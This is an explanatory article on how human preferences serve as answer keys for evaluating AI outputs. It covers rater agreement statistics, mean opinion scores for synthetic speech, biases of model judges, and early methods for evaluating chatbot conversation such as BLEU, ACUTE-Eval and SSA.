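# Human preference as the answer key for naturalness, emotional fit and conversational quality

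## Evaluation without a correct answer

In human preference evaluation, people score or compare an AI system's outputs, and the evaluator treats their combined judgment as the standard of quality. Developers rely on it when there is no reference to check an output against, such as when they test whether a synthetic voice sounds natural or a chatbot's reply suits the user's mood. They also use these judgments to train systems, so a weakness in the standard carries over into the products.

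A maths benchmark can be marked without human preferences, because a question like 17 × 23 has one correct answer, 391. Open-ended tasks are requests that many different replies could satisfy equally well. One example is "write a metaphor about time", a prompt that Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave to dozens of language models in *Artificial Hivemind*. A good reply could compare time to a river or to a moneylender. "Comfort my friend" is harder to mark, because the best message depends on a friend whom the marker has never met. Open-ended requests are common. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 37,426 short English queries that real users had sent to a chatbot, and it classed 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as having a single valid answer.

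A benchmark still needs an answer key, a record of what it counts as right. For open-ended tasks, the usual solution is to ask several people what they prefer and combine their verdicts into one entry per item. A program can mark against this key just as it would against one for maths, but it is much less clear what each entry stands for. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ground-truth illusion" for the habit of treating a pool of possibly conflicting judgments as the one correct reference.

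### How a preference becomes a score

The people who judge outputs, called raters, may be paid workers, experts or ordinary users. They can give one output an absolute rating on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5, or make a pairwise comparison by choosing the better of two outputs, sometimes with a tie allowed. Jiang and colleagues collected 18,750 absolute ratings and 12,500 pairwise comparisons for 50 open-ended prompts. Each item had 25 raters, which is unusually high, since many datasets have three per item.

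Absolute ratings can show whether a reply is any good, which a comparison of two bad replies cannot, but the scores tend to bunch together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) documents this for language models acting as raters, some of which gave an average of between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to replies that had lost a comparison. Most replies look fine in isolation, and a side-by-side comparison can reveal differences that separate scores blur.

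The evaluator combines the judgments for each item into a preference label, the single verdict recorded for that item. The label is usually the majority choice for comparisons and the mean or median for ratings. To rank systems, evaluators fit a model such as Bradley-Terry, which turns many comparisons into one strength score per system.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers have built two substitutes. A reward model is trained on preference labels to predict which output people will prefer; it takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number. A model judge is a general language model prompted to do a rater's job. It receives the question, the reply and either a reference answer or a rubric, as *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and human raters often use one too. None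 of these tools supplies a correct answer where none exists. Developers check reward models and model judges against human labels, and a rubric contains whatever its writer thought mattered.

### What agreement measures

Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same judgment. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people tossing coins over a two-way choice would already agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

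κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters compare the same pairs of replies, and each picks the left-hand reply half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If they actually agree on 70% of the pairs, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces and agree on 17, for a kappa of about 0.7.

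Correcting for chance agreement matters most when raters choose one label much more often than the other. Two raters who each mark 90% of replies as acceptable would agree on 82% of them by chance, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17.

Benchmarks with the same kappa can differ greatly in how disagreement is spread across their items. Agreement would be 70% if every pair of replies divided people about 82 to 18. It would also be 70% if people were unanimous on about 40% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, but then chance would decide the key's answer for most pairs.

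### A 60/40 split, worked through

One reply to the prompt "comfort my friend" might offer only sympathy (A), while another also gives some practical advice (B). If 60% of the evaluator's target population prefers A and 40% prefers B, a model judge that always picks A matches 60% of individual votes. The same judge matches the population's majority label 100% of the time. Both figures are correct, and either could be reported as "agreement with humans".

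In practice nobody polls the whole population. The evaluator recruits a few raters and takes their majority. With three random raters, the chance that all three pick A is 0.6³, or about 0.22, and the chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 0.43. The majority therefore lands on A about 65% of the time. Larger panels do better, but slowly:

| Raters on the item | Majority picks A when 60% prefer it | Majority picks A when 80% prefer it |
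|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% |
| 5 | 68% | 94% |
| 25 | 85% | over 99% |
| 101 | 98% | over 99% |

An answer key built from few raters often gets the population's preferences wrong. When the population splits 60/40 between two replies, a three-rater key records the less popular one about 35% of the time, so a judge that always picked the more popular reply would score only about 65% against it.

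*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected 100 new labels per item for a task in which people decide whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither. The items came from two well-known test sets, and were chosen because the original five raters had split three to two. The majority label changed on 25% of the items from one set and 32% from the other. Because the study relabelled only disputed items, these changes amount to about 4% and 5% of the full sets. In one example, the text describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original raters said this follows, but 93 of the 100 new ones said it was neither certain nor ruled out. Five people drawn at random from the new group would produce the old majority label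 only about three times in a thousand, so either this was one of the rare accidents to expect among thousands of items, or the two groups understood the task differently.

How much this noise matters depends on how the key is used. On the 60/40 pairs, a judge that always picks the favorite scores 65% against three-rater labels, and a judge that always picks the loser scores 35%. The noise narrows the gap between them from 100 points to 30, but the better judge still scores higher. Noisy labels can also be good enough for ranking systems, because errors on single items partly cancel over many comparisons. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) reports that in a speech test for Indian languages, the order of the competing systems became stable with roughly 100 to 200 raters in all, though small differences between adjacent systems remained uncertain. In *Building better AI benchmarks*,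 Korn and Welty (2026) simulated evaluation budgets on datasets about toxicity and offensive speech. They found that an evaluator who only wants to check models against the majority vote should generally spend money on more items, while one who wants to capture the range of opinion needs more raters on each item, often more than ten rather than the usual one to five.

A 60/40 split also caps the score any judge can reach against individual votes, however large the budget. A judge that must give one verdict per pair does best by always picking the majority's favorite, so its highest possible score is the average size of the majority. On a benchmark where half the pairs split 60/40 and half split 90/10, that ceiling is 75%. A judge that scores 72% there is only three points below the ceiling, though 72% sounds mediocre. Of the two benchmarks with a kappa of 0.4, the one with 82/18 splits throughout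 has a ceiling of 82%, and the mixed one has a ceiling of 70%.

A fair comparison between a judge and people scores the judge and one person against the same majority label. On a pair where 60% of raters prefer A, a judge that always picks A matches the majority label 100% of the time, and a random rater matches it 60% of the time. Two random raters agree with each other only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so comparing the judge's 100% with that figure exaggerates its advantage. He and colleagues found this mismatched comparison in published results on commit messages, the notes programmers attach to a change in code. Six people had scored how well each message explained the reason for the change. On the half of the messages that divided them most, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that handles larger panels and ordered scales),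 while the people's agreement with one another was 0.40. When He and colleagues instead compared each person with the median of the other five, the human figure rose to 0.57, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

### Three readings of a preference label

Suppose the key lists "A" for the pair of comforting messages. The evaluator could treat this as a noisy measurement of which message is better, as a fact about one population, or as a fact about one person. On the first reading, the 40% who chose B are mistaken. On the second they are a minority within the population, and on the third they are people whose own answers differ. The arithmetic above does not settle which reading is right.

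Several things support the measurement reading. Raters get tired, misread the question and click the wrong button. Some replies are also plainly worse than others for any audience, such as a message that mistakes a bereavement for a breakup. Averaging also seems to recover a signal that single judgments obscure. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of creative drawing, draws on an earlier collection of ratings for 11,075 drawings. Two raters' creativity scores for the same drawing correlated at 0.39, but the average of eight raters had a reliability of 0.84, which is roughly how well it should correlate with the average of another eight.

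The classic argument for trusting such averages is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time, and the voters err independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. The percentages in the table apply the theorem to voters who each have a 60% chance of being right. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) stresses that the question must have a correct answer. Voters who share evidence or a way of looking at things also tend to go wrong together, so their errors aren't independent. If confident phrasing sways most raters, a panel of a hundred will favor it more consistently than a panel of three. The reliability of 0.84 shows that another panel from the same pool would give similar averages, but that would also be true if the pool merely shared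 a taste.

The population reading requires fewer assumptions. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the target as the probability that a randomly chosen rater from a given population prefers one reply to the other. "60% of these people prefer A" can be true or false without any deeper fact about which message is better, and random sampling provides the independence that Condorcet's theorem needs. A key that records only "A" discards most of the information the raters provided. Li and colleagues would have a judge report the share instead, and the scoring can reward it for doing so. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, and the judge is scored by the squared difference between its reported share for A and each vote (1 for A, 0 for B). A judge that reports 100% has an average error of 0.40, while one that reports 60% has an average error of 0.24. An evaluator who recruits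 different people may get a different key, and so has to say whose preferences count and why.

The personal reading fits many actual uses best. Someone who asks for help comforting a friend wants a message that suits this friend, and a 60% preference for message A among strangers is weak evidence that it will. Experts also differ from one another. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. Before any adaptation, the model exactly matched between 2% and 34% of the scores, depending on the expert. Giving the model an expert's stated criteria made its imitation worse for seven of the nine. This is a problem for rubrics if people cannot write down the criteria they actually use, but the experts stated their criteria in a questionnaire after scoring and may have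 been rationalizing.

A rater's taste is also hard to distinguish from carelessness. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models built to predict each rater separately did worse on raters who disagreed more with the others. Those raters might have unusual preferences, or they might not have been paying attention. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses the same problem in emotion labels by estimating each rater's error rate, so that not every disagreement is counted as real ambiguity.

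Asking the same people twice would help to distinguish random slips from settled taste. If the 40% who chose B did so by random slips, and everyone is equally prone to them, a rater who saw the pair again after forgetting it would repeat the earlier choice only 52% of the time, the same rate at which two different raters agree. If the choice reflects settled taste, nearly everyone would repeat it. In that case, the 60% ceiling applies only to a judge that has to give everybody the same verdict, and a judge that took the individual rater into account could exceed it.

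## Listening tests for natural speech

By the 1980s, engineers were averaging listeners' ratings of sound quality to find out whether a telephone line sounded acceptable. Speech researchers now use this average, called the mean opinion score (MOS), to test how natural a synthetic voice sounds. Rating a clip seems simpler than judging a message to a grieving friend, because the rater only has to listen and give a score.

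The five-point scale comes from P.800, *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality*, a telephone standard that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, approved in 1996. An older standard used a four-point scale, and the ITU deleted that standard as obsolete in 2009.

### From ratings to a score

In a typical test, people hear one clip at a time and rate it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). *TTSDS2* (2025), a benchmark of text-to-speech systems, uses this test and another in which listeners hear two clips and rate the difference in naturalness from −3 to +3. The comparison helps when most systems score near the top of the 1-to-5 scale.

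Some tests use trained experts, who can give the same sound the same score on two occasions, according to Aalto University's textbook chapter *Subjective quality evaluation*. That consistency is useful, but few users of a voice assistant listen like experts. Other researchers recruit ordinary people online, and ITU-T's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021) gives advice on how to do it.

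The question listeners answer varies from test to test. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, told listeners that the voice was synthetic, and that some such voices sound natural while others sound artificial or discontinuous. They then asked listeners to rate the voice's "overall quality" from very bad to very good. A listener could reasonably mark down a lifelike voice for background hiss, or a clear one for flat intonation.

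Suppose 30 people rate a clip, and 6 of them give it a 5, 12 a 4, 9 a 3 and 3 a 2. The ratings add up to 111, so the MOS is 111 / 30 = 3.7. Their standard deviation, s, is about 0.92, which gives a 95% confidence interval of

MOS ± 1.96 × s / √n = 3.7 ± 1.96 × 0.92 / √30 ≈ 3.7 ± 0.33

About 95% of intervals built this way would contain the average that the whole population of listeners would give. Halving the width takes four times as many people. In practice each person rates many clips, which makes it easy to overstate the precision. If the same 30 people rated ten clips each, using n = 300 would shrink the interval to ±0.10, but a generous listener rates all ten clips generously, so the test still has only 30 independent opinions.

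Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter, in *Are we using enough listeners?* (2015), found that over 60% of the papers they examined from a 2014 speech conference used fewer than 20 listeners. When they reanalyzed a large naturalness test from 2013, the pattern of significant differences became stable only with more than 30 listeners.

### What moves the score

The interval accounts only for variation in who took part, not for the choice of question, which researchers often don't report. Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Stuck in the MOS pit*, surveyed papers from two speech conferences in 2021 and 2022. Most did not report the labels on the scale, the size of its steps or the instructions to listeners, and many left it unclear whether people had rated naturalness or overall quality. Cooper and Yamagishi review earlier experiments showing that the wording of the question can change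 the scores. The same clip can also score differently when heard alone, in a paragraph or in a dialogue, and scores from one setting do not necessarily correlate with those from another.

The choice of listeners can reverse a ranking. *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS More Rigorously* (2023) compared three text-to-speech systems using workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. When anyone could take part, FastSpeech2 scored higher than Tacotron2. When only the 29 workers who had scored above 70% on a screening test could take part, VITS scored highest, followed by Tacotron2 and then FastSpeech2, and all the differences were statistically significant. The second ranking is the better measurement if the screening removed people who weren't paying attention, but the screening also changed whose opinions the scores represent.

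Cooper and Yamagishi tested how a system's score depends on the other systems in the test. They started from an earlier experiment in which people rated clips from 187 sources, mostly synthesis systems from over a decade of research, with some recordings of real speech. They then ran four new tests with 200 native English speakers in total, keeping the top 93 sources, then the top 46, 23 and 11. In the original experiment, no clip from the top 11 had received a 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, and the score of one system from 2011 fell by 1.28 points, although its clips were the same. Cooper and Yamagishi use the term "range-equalizing bias" for people's tendency to use the whole scale, whatever the quality of what they hear. The effect was only partial, since high ratings remained more common than low ones.

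The narrower test also separated good systems better. Of the 55 pairs among the top 11 sources, 2 differed significantly in the original experiment and 25 in the new one. Each source received a similar number of ratings, 304 in the original and 384 in the new test, though the 384 came from only 24 people and so were less independent. The sources also ranked differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.31 between the two tests. The original experiment's scale covered such a wide range of quality that it barely separated the best voices.

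Tacotron 2's developers reported a MOS of 4.53 in 2018, but a 2020 study gave it 4.20 and a 2022 study gave it 3.01. Its scores may have fallen because listeners were comparing it with better systems. Cooper and Yamagishi point out that the listeners, sentences and training data also differed, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from stronger competition. A MOS therefore means little unless readers know what question the listeners were asked, who they were and which other voices they heard. For the same reason, *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) advises researchers to include competing systems in their own listening test instead of citing scores from other papers.

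### From sentences to conversations

A voice that reads single sentences well can still be awkward to talk to if it replies too late or never says "um". In *Conversational Speech Naturalness Predictor* (March 2026), Xu, Gaur and colleagues tested whether MOS predictors can detect this awkwardness. These models are trained on listeners' ratings to estimate the score of a new clip.

Xu and colleagues used two sets of recordings from Meta, one of 6,579 synthetic dialogues between a user and an assistant, and one of 490 live conversations between staff and an assistant that could listen and speak at the same time. At least five people rated each recording from 1 to 5, either for the whole conversation or for the assistant's side. The raters heard both speakers in either case, so bad timing could lower the assistant's score.

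The two existing predictors, NISQA and UTMOSv2, expect one sentence from one speaker. Xu and colleagues therefore cut each recording into utterances, scored them separately and averaged the results. On the synthetic dialogues the correlations with human ratings were negative:

| Predictor | Whole conversation, synthetic | Assistant, synthetic | Assistant, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISQA | −0.18 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
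| UTMOSv2 | −0.19 | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| New predictor, both speakers' audio | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| New predictor, one audio channel | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

A predictor trained on read sentences learns what listeners prefer in read speech. Xu and colleagues think the old predictors gave high scores to formal speech and low scores to chatty speech, while people in a conversation found the chatty speech more natural. They did not test this directly, but it would explain why the correlations were negative instead of merely weak.

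Their own predictor divides the recording into 30-second segments and runs each speaker's audio separately through the encoder of Whisper, a speech-recognition model trained on about 680,000 hours of audio. The encoder turns the sound into a sequence of lists of numbers, which the predictor averages into one list per speaker. It then joins the two lists, and a small neural network converts them into a naturalness score for the segment. The final score is the average over all segments.

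Using both speakers' audio helped on the synthetic dialogues but hurt on the live ones, probably because the training data contained only synthetic users. The improvement on live conversations was also small. The best version reached 0.36, compared with 0.31 for UTMOSv2 when Xu and colleagues used its lowest utterance score instead of its average. One badly garbled sentence seems to lower both human and predicted ratings of a whole conversation.

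Whether a correlation of 0.57 is good depends on how consistent the raters were. Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *GSRM*, another Meta paper with datasets of the same names and sizes, by randomly splitting each recording's raters into two groups. The groups' averages correlated at 0.53, which Shen and colleagues treat as an upper bound for any predictor. The real ceiling is higher, because a half-panel's average is noisier than the full panel's and a predictor adds no rater noise. If raters err independently, the full panel's average has a reliability of 2 × 0.53 / (1 + 0.53), or about 0.7. A perfect predictor of the raters' shared opinion would correlate with that average at √0.7, or about 0.83. So 0.57 is well short of perfect, even though it exceeds 0.53. In the scores for commit messages, He and colleagues found the same kind of mismatched comparison.

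### Model judges that listen

A general model can also judge speech, as it can text, but it needs to pick up the relevant sounds. Shen and colleagues gave Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model from 2025, five clips with human ratings as examples and had it score others. Its scores correlated with people's at −0.05 on the synthetic dialogues and 0.14 on the live ones. When they gave it written descriptions of pitch, loudness and timing instead of audio, the correlations rose to 0.13 and 0.19.

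In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (September 2026), Huo, Mehta and colleagues looked for features of the sound that sway speech judges. They tested six judges: four that developers had trained to evaluate speech and two general Gemini models. Five of the six could compare pairs of clips. The researchers ran each pair in both orders, which proved necessary because in one experiment a judge chose the second clip in 92% of its decisive comparisons.

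The loudness test used 80 synthetic sentences, with the volume raised or lowered by 3 or 6 decibels and nothing else changed. The length test used 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one concise and one with richer wording. It also included versions of the concise clips padded with silence or with the speech repeated, to separate duration from content. The emotion test used recordings of ten people who had each read the same 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices.

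Fifteen listeners then compared 60 of the pairs, giving 449 judgments of which clip had better "overall naturalness and speech quality". The table shows how often people and judges chose the altered clip, with a tie counting as half:

| Comparison | Listeners | Average of five judges | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder or original | 61% | 58% | 54–62% |
| Richer or concise wording | 55% | 71% | 57–85% |
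| Sad or neutral | 22% | 40% | 33–56% |
| Happy or neutral | 41% | 53% | 47–60% |

The judges differed most clearly from listeners on wording. All five judges favored the richer sentence, while listeners had no reliable preference. Duration alone did not cause the judges' preference. They chose the silence-padded clip only 41% of the time and the repeated one 46%, but they chose richer wording over a padded clip of equal length 70% of the time. Instructing one Gemini model to ignore length barely changed its preference.

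The judges and the listeners agreed on loudness, but Huo and colleagues still count the judges' preference for louder speech as an error, because turning up the volume does not improve the speech. They take the listeners' preference as the standard for wording and emotion. Treating loudness differently is reasonable, since anyone can turn up the volume on a phone, but it means they relied on an idea of quality that they did not get from listeners.

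The emotion results raise a problem with the word "natural". Those recordings were all of real people, so they were all natural in the sense of sounding human, but listeners preferred the neutral version to the sad one by a wide margin. Acted sadness may sound forced, especially in a sentence asking where someone's breakfast is. One judge called the speaker in the sad reading of that sentence "highly artificial and robotic" and gave the reading 2 out of 10, compared with 9 for the neutral one.

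Listeners who judged the same pair disagreed more about happy speech than about any other condition, so the 41% probably reflects divided preferences rather than a slight preference for neutral delivery that everyone shared. Huo and colleagues measured this disagreement with entropy, which would reach 1.58 if listeners divided evenly between happy, neutral and a tie. It was 1.31 for the happy pairs and 0.76 for the sad ones. Three of the five judges significantly favored happy speech, so they disagreed with the average listener but agreed with many individual listeners. The study had only 15 happy pairs and 112 judgments of them, too few to show which people prefer which voice. Listeners also didn't know what the voice was for, and a cheerful tone that suits a birthday reminder would be wrong for a fraud alert.

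Some of these effects did not show up in single scores. One judge gave the louder and the original clips exactly the same marks but chose the louder one 59% of the time in direct comparison. Huo and colleagues also checked the written explanations of a different judge, UniSRM, which preferred the louder clips too. The explanations discussed prosody and naturalness but never used the words "loud" or "volume".

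### Voting and rubrics

Listeners who vote for the better of two clips choose their own criteria, whereas a rubric gives them all the same criteria, which should make their answers more consistent. In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on spoken dialogues with ten AI systems and included replies from human speakers for comparison. They kept 1,602 pairwise votes and converted them into Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. Separately, people graded replies against seven to nine yes/no criteria, some of which applied to every reply and others only to a particular dialogue. A language model drafted the dialogue-specific criteria and people revised them.

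The two methods gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the eleven entries. Most of that agreement comes from the weaker systems, which ranked at the bottom under both methods. The order of the top four AI systems differed considerably between the methods. Voters ranked Step-Audio-Chat first and GPT-4o Realtime fourth, but on the rubric GPT-4o Realtime came first and Step-Audio-Chat third. Only 19 Elo points separated the two in the votes, so Step-Audio-Chat should win about 53% of direct comparisons. That difference could be noise, and Du and colleagues trust only large gaps under either method. The human speakers came fifth in the votes and seventh on the rubric, so sounding human was not enough to rank first under either method.

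Model judges agreed with people more closely on the rubric than on the votes. But on nonverbal sounds, such as background noise, their correlation with human scores was close to zero when they received raw audio and often exceeded 0.85 when they received a transcript with the sounds written in. The higher figure leaves out the task of detecting the sounds, which the judges did poorly, because the transcript already labeled them.

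*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) reports even closer agreement between model judges and human graders. The benchmark has 452 recorded conversations in which people hesitate, correct themselves and change their minds. Contributors wrote 1,712 yes/no criteria for the last replies in these conversations, such as whether the reply avoids mentioning leather products. A system passes only if its reply meets every criterion. The best model judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, had a kappa of 0.87 with the human graders.

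This agreement is far higher than in the tests of naturalness, but the judge grades only the text of the reply. A warm voice and a flat monotone would earn the same mark, which Gosai and colleagues call a key limitation. Their criteria cover whether a system remembered what the user said, followed instructions and stayed consistent. The rubric probably measures these qualities more reliably than a vote does, because a voter might overlook a forgotten nut allergy in a pleasant reply. For naturalness of speech, the rubric measures something different that is easier to check.

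Breaking a question into parts does not guarantee agreement when people still have to judge the sound. Shen and colleagues had raters score intonation, pacing, expressiveness and several other features alongside overall human-likeness, and the correlation between half-panels of those raters was 0.53. That figure isn't directly comparable with the kappa of 0.87 for yes/no questions, but it suggests that much of the higher agreement comes from asking about facts in a text. A better test would compare replies with the same words but different delivery, and check whether those that score higher on a rubric about sound also win more votes.

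Rubrics can also reward longer replies, which have more chances to meet a criterion. Gosai and colleagues included criteria for what a reply should leave out, but systems with longer replies still scored higher on average. The researchers read the replies of the top-scoring Gemini models and concluded that better understanding, rather than padding, explained most of their success. Voting has a similar weakness, as people in *MTalk-Bench* chose the longer reply 56.5% of the time.

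### How much naturalness matters to users

An evaluator who grades only the words can still predict satisfaction if users care mostly about what the assistant says. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, collected 776 ratings, each given after a ten-minute conversation with one of seven voice assistants. Participants rated their overall satisfaction and four qualities on a six-point scale. Satisfaction correlated at 0.77 with the quality of the responses and at 0.78 with how well the assistant helped them reach their goal. Its correlation with naturalness was 0.63, the lowest of the four.

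Yet all seven assistants scored worst on naturalness, and robotic speech was the most common complaint, appearing in 43% of dissatisfied cases. This is compatible with the correlation, which shows only which qualities vary with satisfaction. If every assistant had an equally robotic voice, the voice could annoy everyone without explaining why some people were happier than others. Gan and colleagues' study came fairly close to this, since five of the seven assistants used the same speech synthesizer. The choice of tasks probably mattered too. Users had a goal, such as booking a flight, in 80% of the conversations, and only 20% were open chat, where there is less to judge besides the conversation itself.

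## Early tests of chatbot conversation

Users in open chat have no set task, such as booking a flight, so an evaluator cannot check whether the assistant completed it. In the mid-2010s, researchers building chatbots for casual conversation often compared each reply with what a person had said at the same point in a recorded conversation. They borrowed this method from machine translation, where good translations of the same sentence tend to share many words. But good replies to the same message may have no words in common, and researchers came to rely on human judgment instead.

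### Many good replies, one reference

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which two people are planning their evening and one suggests a movie. In the reference reply, the other turns it down and asks for something active. A chatbot that said yes and mentioned a new film about Turing would have replied just as well, but its reply would have no words in common with the reference. The one-to-many problem is that a conversation can continue well in many ways, but the record contains only one of them.

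BLEU, a standard score for translations, counts the runs of words that a reply shares with the reference. For a reply as long as the reference, the version that looks at single words and word pairs is

BLEU-2 = √(share of words matched × share of word pairs matched)

The reply about the Turing film scores 0. Suppose another chatbot said, "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's see a movie." This reply makes no sense, but six of its nine words and five of its eight word pairs match the reference reply, so it scores √(6/9 × 5/8), or about 0.65.

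Liu and colleagues tested nine such scores against people's ratings. They used 20 contexts from Twitter conversations and 20 from technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each context had five candidate replies: one drawn at random from elsewhere, three from chatbots and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the ratings from 23 of them.

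On the Twitter conversations, BLEU-2 matched the human ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.36. On the Ubuntu chats, none of the nine automatic scores correlated significantly with the ratings. Disagreement among the volunteer raters cannot explain these results, because the average ratings of two random halves of the group correlated at about 0.95. That correlation is high partly because the replies ranged from random to human-written, but the same range should have made it easy for the automatic scores to correlate with the ratings.

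Some of these scores had also shown statistically significant differences between chatbots, so a researcher who never asked people to rate the replies could easily have mistaken the scores for measures of quality. More reference replies would help, but Liu and colleagues thought word-overlap scores would need too many of them. They expected BLEU to work better in narrow tasks, where there are fewer good ways to say something.

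### What to ask people

Researchers who relied on raters had to choose how much of a conversation a rater should judge at a time and what to ask. Facebook's *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) had people compare whole conversations. Google's *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) asked two questions about every reply and called the result the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA). *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) had raters look for particular behaviors.

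| Method | What the rater judges | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACUTE-Eval | Two whole conversations | "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" (or a question about another quality) | Share of comparisons won |
| SSA | One reply in context | Does it make sense? If so, is it specific to this context? | Average of the two percentages |
| ABC-Eval | One reply in context | Does it show this behavior? (asked for 16 behaviors) | Share of replies showing each behavior |

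A rater who sees a single reply cannot tell whether the chatbot will repeat it two turns later. Li and colleagues therefore showed raters two complete conversations side by side and asked them to compare one speaker from each, with no ties allowed. They preferred this to having raters score each conversation separately, because some raters are more generous than others and the first chatbots a rater encounters affect their later scores.

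Li and colleagues chose the wording of their questions by testing 13 of them on conversations between a human and a weak chatbot. When they asked which speaker was more boring, 70% of raters gave the most common answer. When they told raters to assume that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and asked which was more interesting, 87% did. But each wording got only about 20 answers, all about a single hand-picked pair, so one person's answer could shift the result by about five points. Raters who agree on an easy pair may still disagree on a close one, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that high agreement does not prove that people understood a question as intended.

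In the main test, raters compared seven chatbots and human speakers who had chatted in the role of an invented character. The human speakers beat the best chatbot, Polyencoder, in only 53% of comparisons on the long-conversation question. Polyencoder selected existing messages instead of writing its own.

The researchers also tried a cheaper version in which each chatbot talked to itself. This gave nearly the same ranking, except that a model from the company Hugging Face dropped from fourth of the seven chatbots to last because its self-chats quickly broke down. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), a later Facebook paper, used ACUTE-Eval as its main test and kept the wording of the questions. Its developers used self-chats for some design choices and conversations with people only in the final stage.

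Google developed the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) to test Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on public social media conversations. Raters marked a reply as not making sense if anything about it seemed confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If it did make sense, they decided whether it was specific. For example, if someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other remarks, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific.

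The second question, whether a reply was specific, was meant to stop chatbots from scoring well by being vague. Adiwardana and colleagues built a trivial bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters said that 70% of its replies made sense, compared with 62% of DialoGPT's. None of the trivial bot's replies were specific, while 39% of DialoGPT's were. DialoGPT therefore had the higher SSA, the average of the two percentages, at 51% compared with 35%.

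In free conversations of 14 to 28 turns, the full version of Meena scored 79% and people scored 86%. People made sense 97% of the time but were specific only 75% of the time. The two scores are not quite comparable, because the human conversations came from company volunteers who knew they were talking to a person, while the people who talked to Meena knew it was an experimental chatbot.

SSA scores are also hard to compare across studies, as mean opinion scores are for speech. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) reused the metric for a chatbot with a fixed role, with questions in a different language. Its developers collected 100 new conversations between people as a baseline instead of relying on Google's human score.

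Adiwardana and colleagues proposed the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) as a proxy for human-likeness. When they asked raters directly whether replies looked human, the results correlated closely with SSA across systems (R² = 0.96). The comparison included only a handful of systems, ranging from weak chatbots to people, so it provides little evidence about whether SSA could distinguish between two good chatbots. Raters agreed only moderately even on the simple questions of whether a reply made sense (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.42) and whether it was specific (0.30).

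Both companies favored questions that raters answered consistently, which can leave out qualities that people care about but judge differently. Adiwardana and colleagues avoided more subjective questions partly because raters agreed less on them, and they listed empathy among the qualities SSA did not cover. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot built for long-term engagement, scored only 31%. The low score was partly fair, because its replies often made no sense or were generic, but it did not reflect the empathy and personality that volunteers reported after talking to it.

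### Labeling behaviors

Finch and colleagues tested several evaluation methods on the same conversations. Forty-six students held 400 text conversations with four chatbots, 100 with each, averaging 30 turns. The students rated each conversation afterwards and said which one in each pair was better. A separate group of 125 paid raters then judged the conversations in four ways.

Three of these methods used the same eight dimensions: consistency, emotional understanding, engagingness, grammaticality, informativeness, proactivity, relevance and overall quality. Raters scored whole conversations from 1 to 5, scored individual replies from 1 to 5, or compared two conversations. In the fourth method, ABC-Eval, raters answered yes or no for each of 16 behaviors, such as ignoring what the user had just said, contradicting the chatbot's earlier words or showing a lack of empathy.

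A second rater repeated the work on 100 of the conversations. Raters agreed more on most behavior labels than on most ratings and comparisons. Training may partly explain the higher agreement, because people had to practice on three sample conversations and pass a test before they could label behaviors.

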